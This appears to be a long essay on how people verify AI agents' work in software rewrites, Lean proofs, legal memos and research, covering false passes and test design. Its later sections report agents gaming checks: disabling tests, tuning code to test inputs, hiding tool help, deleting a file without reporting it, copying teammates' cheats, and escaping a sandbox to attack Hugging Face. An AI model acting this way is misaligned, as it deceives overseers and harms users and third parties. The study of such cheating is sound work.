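Checks take the least work when somebody else has already written them. In *Grit*, Chacon describes using agents to rewrite Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in Rust. Thousands of people had built Git over 20 years, and it came with a large test suite, all of which the new version passes.

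Many older programs lack this head start. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes systems whose code no longer fully shows how they should behave, because other teams rely on habits and workarounds that nobody recorded. Developers have to discover those expectations before they can write tests, so F includes that effort.

Mathematicians can spread the work of checking over many proofs in a similar way. In November 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, people and agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs. Once experts have examined a definition, they don't have to examine a new version of it for every proof that uses it.

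### Four large projects

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five companies or projects that have recently undertaken complete rewrites, which software companies long regarded as reckless. It cites the programmer Joel Spolsky, who called Netscape's rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. The article attributes the recent rewrites to the low cost of writing code with AI. Easy checking probably helped too, since the new code can be compared against a working program.

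Sumner had to decide whether to trust Bun's checks, which were the test suite, the compiler and the reviewing agents. An agent can hide a failing test by disabling it, so Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. Sumner also read much of the old and new code side by side and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Passing every test was enough for Sumner to adopt the new code as the basis for further work, but not to release it. The code then went through eleven rounds of AI security review.

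GitHub's rewrite was more gradual, moving the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked 128 separate sets of changes. If those sets contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, which is a lot to read closely.

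Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, and teammates reviewed it. The agents' model use cost about $120,000. People also had to decide how far to trust the new software in use. GitHub measured the largest speed gains when it ran inside another program's process, but left that mode off by default.

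Mathematics allows a stricter check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. An earlier version from 1993 contained an error that Wiles needed a collaborator's help to fix.

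Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a separate effort to formalize the theorem, checked Anthropic's proof independently and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it passed. Compiling the proof on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library, but the check took very little of a mathematician's time. The check is also just as reliable when more agents contribute. Dozens of agents wrote the September proof, and Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 later reproduced it.

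The kernel could not measure the proof's value. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound, and found that the Lean version added essentially nothing to the mathematics. Buzzard's own project has £1 million over five years and includes a guide for exploring the modern proof, whereas Anthropic formalized an older one.

Axiom's project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups required more human judgment. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and some 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The kernel checked every step, but a person has to read more to understand what the theorem says than with Fermat's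 Last Theorem, which fits on one line. The list includes 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and each needs a correct definition.

The team also could not follow the published proof exactly. It had to resolve many small slips and 34 notable departures from the published record, and it consulted experts in the field. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument and used another route. The theorem is true, but Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that its proof was wrong. When a step fails, the kernel can show that the argument has a gap, but a mathematician has to judge whether the gap comes from the agent's translation or the original paper, and whether the theorem can be saved.

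## Why are legal judgment and research expensive to check?

Lean's kernel showed Axiom's team where steps in the classification proof failed. Software can similarly help a lawyer check the citations in an agent's memo, but not whether the advice is good. A scientist reading an agent's research plan has much the same problem. In both fields, some checks take a minute or two, while others require much of the time and knowledge needed to do the work itself.

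### Quick and slow checks in law

Lawyers argue from past court decisions, so legal documents cite a lot of them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the AI citation errors they found in real court filings into five kinds:

- The cited case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quoted words do not appear in the decision.
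- The case is real but does not support the author's statement about it.

Anyone with access to the decisions can find the first four by comparing the document with a record. The fifth takes more reading, because a quotation from a dissenting judge can have the right case name, page and wording and still express a view that the court rejected.

None of the five covers what the author left out. An agent can cite a case that supports the client, but it can't show as briefly that no court has decided the opposite. The lawyer has to search for contrary cases, and that search was a large part of the work they delegated.

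The missing authority may be a change in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models on Indian law and found them reliable on established contract principles and older cases. They did worse where legislation had changed the rules, as with the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which governs when a court can make someone carry out a contract. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked there at 31.7%. An answer based on the old rule can cite real cases and quote them accurately, so it would pass a citation check.

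The legal argument itself is also hard to check. If a contract requires "reasonable notice", two competent lawyers can disagree about whether ten days is enough. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal claims into a formal language so that a program could check arguments as Lean checks mathematical proofs, but concedes that legal questions often allow competing readings. Even if the program confirmed that a conclusion follows from one reading, a lawyer would still have to predict which reading a judge will adopt, and the ruling may come years after the advice.

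### The verification-value paradox

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. His reasons are that AI lacks transparency and a connection to reality, and that lawyers have duties to be honest and not mislead the court.

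Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The paper's conclusion, which the legal news site Above the Law quotes, states more firmly that the net value of AI to legal practice is "grossly overestimated" because people underestimate the cost of verification.

A given memo takes the same time to check whether the agent wrote it in five minutes or five hours, so the paradox doesn't hold for that memo if taken literally to mean that checking takes longer whenever the agent gets faster. But a lawyer who delegates the memo does have to read the cases during the review instead of while writing.

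Newer models also give the lawyer more to check. Liu and colleagues found that these models put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions that had been cited a median of over 500 times, while the median for cases cited by one version of GPT-4o was 105. A lawyer is less likely to know the more obscure cases already.

The paradox is therefore more plausible as a claim about tasks where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique in Slaw, argues that the paradox lacks new empirical evidence and points out that lawyers adopt AI for parts of a file rather than all of it. A firm might avoid using agents for legal research but still use them to sort a client's emails by date.

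Some claims about how much legal agents save leave out the cost of checking. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a system of legal agents that costs $0.81 per matter to run, against an estimated $4,399 for human lawyers. Nobody timed lawyers on the same matters, and the $0.81 excludes the supervising lawyer's review. At the $349 an hour assumed in the human estimate, one hour of review costs about 430 times as much as running the agents on a matter. *Parthenon Law* does not claim that the system can work alone. It says that lawyers review a draft instead of writing one, and that the draft is tied to its sources and flags its own doubtful points, which leaves the lawyers' hours for legal judgment.

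### Reviewing a ten-page memo

Suppose a client wants to cancel a supply contract, and a lawyer asks an agent for a ten-page memo on whether that is allowed. The memo has 40 citations and would have taken the lawyer 12 hours to write without the agent. The review times below are illustrative. In the first column, the citations are plain text. In the second, each statement links to the passage it relies on, and a program has already looked up every cited case in a complete database.

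| What the lawyer checks | Plain citations | Linked sources |
|---|---|---|
| Each case exists under that name and number | 80 min | 5 min |
| The page numbers and quotations are right | 120 min | 20 min |
| Each case is still good law | 40 min | 10 min |
| Each case supports the statement | 240 min | 120 min |
| Nothing important is missing | 90 min | 90 min |
| The argument is sound and fits the client's facts | 60 min | 60 min |
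| Total | 630 min | 305 min |

With plain citations, the review takes 88% as long as writing the memo. Delegation would then save time only if almost nine in ten of the agent's memos were acceptable, and even a perfect agent would save only 90 minutes, which is close to the negligible value Yuvaraj describes. With linked sources, that threshold falls to 42%, and a perfect agent would save nearly seven hours.

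The checks in the last two rows take two and a half hours in both reviews, which is about a quarter of the first review and half of the second. The lawyer would still spend that time even if the other four checks took none.

The 90 minutes for omissions also differs from the other figures because a search for missing cases has no definite end. The lawyer can finish looking up 40 cases, but stops searching for missing ones when another hour no longer seems worth it. The agent can help by listing its search terms and the cases it rejected, with reasons, so that the lawyer can look for gaps in the search before repeating any of it. The lawyer would have spent some of those 90 minutes anyway if a junior lawyer had written the memo.

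The savings in the first four rows depend on access to the decisions. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, because many page numbers appear only in paid databases. Most of the errors it reported were not real errors. It flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, and an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds of them.

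Canada has a free case-law database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, and a tribunal there described confirming that a case exists as "a simple search". American courts can't assume that checking is so easy, because commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Checking the same 40 citations can therefore cost much more in the United States than in Canada.

### How often are the citations wrong?

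Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations to see whether false ones were becoming less common. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match. The share of false citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

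At GPT-5.1's rate, a memo with 40 citations would contain between two and three false ones on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. Even at the 1.23% rate, the chance would be 39%. For a lawyer to have a 95% chance of getting a memo with no false citations without checking it, the agent would have to get no more than about one citation in 800 wrong.

The latest models may be much closer to that. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any. But the test asked for short literature reviews, and some other models still invented sources.

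Specialist legal tools retrieve real documents before answering, which reduces made-up material but doesn't prevent errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that measured error rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools. Those figures are for older versions of the products, and they aren't comparable to the 6.57%, which is a share of citations rather than of answers.

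*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. A copy from April 2026 had 1,352 cases. By 12 October, the list had grown by over 60% to 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill.

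The list can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. It also misses every invented case that no judge noticed, and it grows faster if judges look harder. Still, somebody filed each document on the list without checking the citations properly, which would have taken a few minutes per citation.

### Why do people skip the quick check?

Some lawyers did not know they needed to check AI output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told judges they had no idea AI could fabricate information, or had treated it like Westlaw, a database of real decisions. That excuse has become harder to believe, but lawyers also tell courts that they had no time. In the memo example, confirming that the cases exist takes 80 minutes with plain citations, and a lawyer on a deadline can save all 80 by trusting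 the agent.

The person who skips the check also leaves much of the work to others. Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to search for a case that doesn't exist, which can take longer than confirming a real one.

People without a lawyer have the most to gain from AI and the hardest time checking it. Many can't use commercial legal databases, and courts have found that they often don't know AI invents cases. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users of taking legal advice from AI. A minority described verifying the advice, by comparing answers from several models or asking other users. Some of the others may have checked without saying so, but the study concludes that people commonly acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

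*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court penalties have made failing to check worse for them than checking. The growth of Charlotin's list counts against this, and so does the fact that some judges have raised penalties after finding that lighter ones did not work. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the list leaves out lawyers who check. Liu and colleagues also report that people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose, account for a growing share of the cases each year.

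### What has to be checked in research?

A reviewer of research has to answer several questions that a test suite can't, including whether the result is new. Checking for novelty is like the search for missing cases, since no short piece of evidence can show that nobody has published the idea before.

A reviewer also has to check whether the method can support the conclusion. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the reason may be that they also exercise more. The paper may never mention exercise, so the reviewer has to think of it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge the methods of 1,099 machine-learning proposals. There is no answer key, so it uses the soundness scores that human reviewers gave the original papers.

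The reviewer also has to find out what happened to the data, which can mean reading a lot of code and notes. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects that agents carried out at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated when told to raise a score, and someone who read only the final result might not notice.

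Finally, somebody has to decide whether the result matters. A correct, original and careful study can still be a waste of time, and experts disagree about which studies are.

### When experts disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and the study recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

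Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

In transcripts of the discussions, misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 32% of the disagreements. More time might resolve many of these, and a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. But 44% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, or from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. A longer review would not necessarily resolve those disagreements.

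To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Even on these clear cases, they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal only 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

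Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Developers might be able to correct this fault through training.

For someone delegating research, the human figure matters more than the AI one. An expert who rejects an agent's proposal can't be confident that a second expert would agree, so paying for another review may not settle whether the proposal is good. The acceptance rate in the break-even formula then depends partly on who reviews the work. Agreement also doesn't show who is right, because TASTE compares opinions about studies that nobody had carried out.

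Other tests of research judgment disagree, partly because they define it differently. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the reverse: agents matched human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approach. It scored proposals by their resemblance to what researchers published the following year, so an original idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

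### Research with a score

Agents do far better at research when somebody has already decided how to measure success. In August 2026, the same month as TASTE, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both studies came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and concerned AI safety research, but public tests could score all ten faults in this one.

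Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests and combined the scores so that failing to improve on any test reduced the total to zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. Another test stayed hidden from the agents to show whether the improvement was real.

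For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

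The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But much of the advantage of a cheap check is that it allows so many attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and no expert had to read an attempt to score it. If an expert had spent even an hour on each one, at the $150 an hour that the human researchers earned, checking would have added $22,500.

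People still did the laborious part, which was using their judgment to choose and validate the tests before the agents began. Writing Bun's test suite was similar work. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar advantage in designing experiments. On eight machine-learning problems with scored results, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The problems were fixed in advance, so the model never had to decide which ones were worth solving.

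Research can often be divided in this way. An agent can run the analysis and return it with the data, the code and a link from each number to the calculation behind it. A reviewer can then rerun the code in minutes, but a person still has to judge the choice of question and the meaning of the answer, as with the legal memo. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about combining many such results, because agents that share training data and methods can make the same mistakes. A conclusion drawn from 50 of their studies may be much less certain than 50 separate checks would suggest.

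### More papers than reviewers

Journals and conferences rely on volunteers to review papers. The time it takes to write a paper used to limit how many journals and conferences received, but the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that AI has removed this limit. An AI model can draft 50 papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Monperrus expects overloaded reviewers to start checking papers less thoroughly and eventually to approve whatever they receive.

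*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference now limits each author to five submissions, lists them publicly under the author's name, and requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

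## What happens when work passes its checks but is wrong?

A program with 19 regressions passed Bun's tests, and the ledger in the invoice example passed every check even though it listed a repair as equipment. The break-even formula counts these false passes as successes, which makes delegation look better than it is.

### How a false pass arises

Often the tests cover too little. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of $100 or more, but an agent writes code that gives the discount only above $100. If the tests check only a $50 order and a $200 order, the code passes, and the shop overcharges everyone who spends exactly $100. A test with a $100 order would catch this, but somebody has to think of it.

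The request can also leave out part of what the person wants. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". In all 20 games, the model got help from Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. It won 19 games and drew one, and its final answers never mentioned the help. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. In five more games, the model never used Stockfish, and it lost. Hoang thinks the original wording could be read as allowing or excluding such help, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. The definition took only a paragraph to write, but someone first had to notice that the request needed it.

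Sometimes an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which AI researchers call reward hacking (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes cases from GSO, a set of tasks that ask agents to make existing software run faster. Some agents removed features or tuned the code to the test inputs. The software ran faster in the tests, but people using it for anything else would have gained little or lost features.

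Even a computer-checked proof can be a false pass if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants a Lean proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and the author records balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, and 30 − 50 is defined as 0. The statement is then true of any withdrawal, and an agent can prove it in one line. The proof is valid, but the bank's real program may still let a customer with $30 take out $50. With integers, which include negative numbers, 30 − 50 is −20, and no proof would go through until the program refused such withdrawals. An easy precaution is to try the statement on an obviously wrong program, since a proof that still works shows that the statement is at fault.

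### Would the maintainers have merged it?

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how often code passes its tests without being good enough to use. The code came from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and automated tests then check its changes. In the real projects, a maintainer also reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the main version of the code.

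METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which earlier maintainers had accepted. To correct for rejections due to taste or inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the corrected merge rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the uncorrected rates were 35 points below.

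METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. Even by this standard, the AI scores were roughly half of what the tests suggested, so maintainers being picky about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- It did not fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
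- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Code rejected only for its quality may work today but be harder for someone to change later, so whether to call it a false pass depends on how long the code has to last. The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes merged, but many that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

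The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so passing similar-looking tests can mean quite different things in two projects. METR also measured the gap by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on problems that take about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the problems take a similar amount of time.

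Some features of the study put the agents at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable work. The maintainers also worked on old problems without their usual automated tools, and may have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects often require tests.

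The age of the models matters more, because the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025 and agents have improved greatly since. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release. Nobody has repeated the study with the agents of late 2026, so the current gap between test scores and merge rates is unknown.

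### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It had maintainers review failing changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems, but the sample was not random.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found design flaws and signs that models had seen benchmark problems during training. Some tests rejected correct solutions, as did some in the next benchmark OpenAI audited. OpenAI concluded that the scores were no longer a meaningful measure of programming ability. The design flaws remained even though 93 software developers had screened the problems when the benchmark was built, with three people reviewing each one. Epoch AI once estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10% and now labels the benchmark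 "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended that people switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

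Some tests required details of the code that the request never mentioned. Some requests left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Because of these faults, an agent could do what it was asked and still fail. Other tests checked too little and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the agent-led review found.

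A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best score is 80.3%, so roughly ten percentage points or more of it must come from passes on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to match an overly strict test, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how many.

The coding-agent company Cognition has tried to build a benchmark around the maintainer's decision instead. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe having maintainers write down what would stop them from merging a change. They report spending about 40 hours on each task and say that FrontierCode wrongly passes work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything, and follows the project's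 style and conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, again grading on whether a maintainer would merge the change. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. That score can't be compared with METR's results because the tasks are much harder, but it suggests a large gap between writing code and writing code that a project would accept.

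Spending 40 hours per task makes sense for a benchmark that will be used to test dozens of models, but a firm that wants a single change would be better off writing it by hand.

### How often do agents game their checks?

Gaming of checks is hard to measure because a successful cheat looks like a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) solved this by taking coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the request. In one example, the tests require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input (Reiter, 2025, *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*). An honest agent has to fail or report the contradiction, so every pass is a cheat and nobody needs to interpret the agent's behaviour. Kellogg (2025) lists cheating rates of 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. Stronger models generally cheated more.

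The latest figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
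| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan considers an agent to be cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion did free up space, so a check on free space alone would have passed.

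The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but margins of this size can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The fall from GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tasks doesn't measure progress, because agents in ImpossibleBench could only cheat or fail, whereas Gray Swan's tasks can be done properly. Comparing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 is fairer because both faced the same scenarios. The rate fell by about ten percentage points between those two models.

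Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task and on what the agent has seen. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated.

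Rejecting a cheat did not help much, because most agents copied it even when the shared record labelled it as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). False passes may therefore come in clusters when a firm runs agents in teams, and somebody has to hide rejected cheats from the other agents as well as keep them out of the product.

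Gaming can also harm people who aren't involved in the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Much less is known about ordinary work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents and classes 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and people complain only about what they notice. Some cheating goes undetected even in controlled tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

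### What is a pass worth?

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, or small changes to a program, and 60 of them are right. If 95% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones pass the tests, 57 right patches and 12 wrong ones get through, so 83% of the passing patches are right. If 80% of the wrong patches pass instead, 32 wrong ones get through, and only 64% of the passing patches are right, barely more than the 60% that were right before testing.

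In general, if a share p of the work is right, and right work passes at rate a and wrong work at rate b, the share of passing work that is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is easier to see with odds. Before the tests, the odds that a patch is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pass multiplies those odds by a/b, the rate at which right patches pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. With the better tests, a/b is about 3.2, which raises the odds to 4.75, or 83%. With the worse tests, it is about 1.2, which raises them only to 1.8. If wrong work passes a check as often as right work, a/b is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the work is right, however many tests the check contains.

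The next table keeps a at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Share right before the tests | If 5% of wrong work passes | If 30% passes | If 80% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 44% | 23% |
| 60% | 97% | 83% | 64% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

Work from a weak agent needs a much better check before a pass can be trusted. If the agent is right only one time in five, most of the work that passes the 30% tests is wrong, but the same tests are good enough for many purposes if the agent is right nine times in ten.

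Tests that reject correct work also make a pass less informative. If tests pass only 70% of correct patches and still pass 30% of wrong ones, the share of passing patches that are correct falls from 83% to 78%. The firm also has 18 correct patches to redo or argue about instead of three.

False passes also distort the break-even formula. In the first example, 69 patches pass but only 57 are usable. Using the pass rate as the acceptance rate would overstate the saving by 12% of production cost, or by 32% with the worse tests.

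### Goodhart's law

None of these rates is fixed. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A firm might find that 30% of ordinary mistakes get past its tests. An agent that is trying to pass those tests makes fewer ordinary mistakes and more of the kind that pass, so b rises. (Economists have a related model of workers who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure.)

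The law can apply even when the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose the agent gets 60 of the 100 tasks right every time and can't do the other 40 at all. If its work fails the tests, it tries again, up to five attempts in total. Each wrong attempt has a 30% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. All 60 right patches pass, along with about 33 wrong ones. The share of passing patches that are right therefore drops from 83% with one attempt to 64% with five, the same drop as from switching to the worse set of tests.

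The earlier case for retrying is weaker when the only check is a test that some wrong work can pass, because retries then produce more false passes as well as more correct results. A firm can limit this by recording how many attempts each result took and reviewing more carefully those that needed several.

### Making a pass worth more

The usual remedy is to keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them. An agent that has fitted its code to the visible tests will then probably fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The hidden tests did very little to improve the detection of cheating. An AI judge that read the code did well in clear-cut cases.

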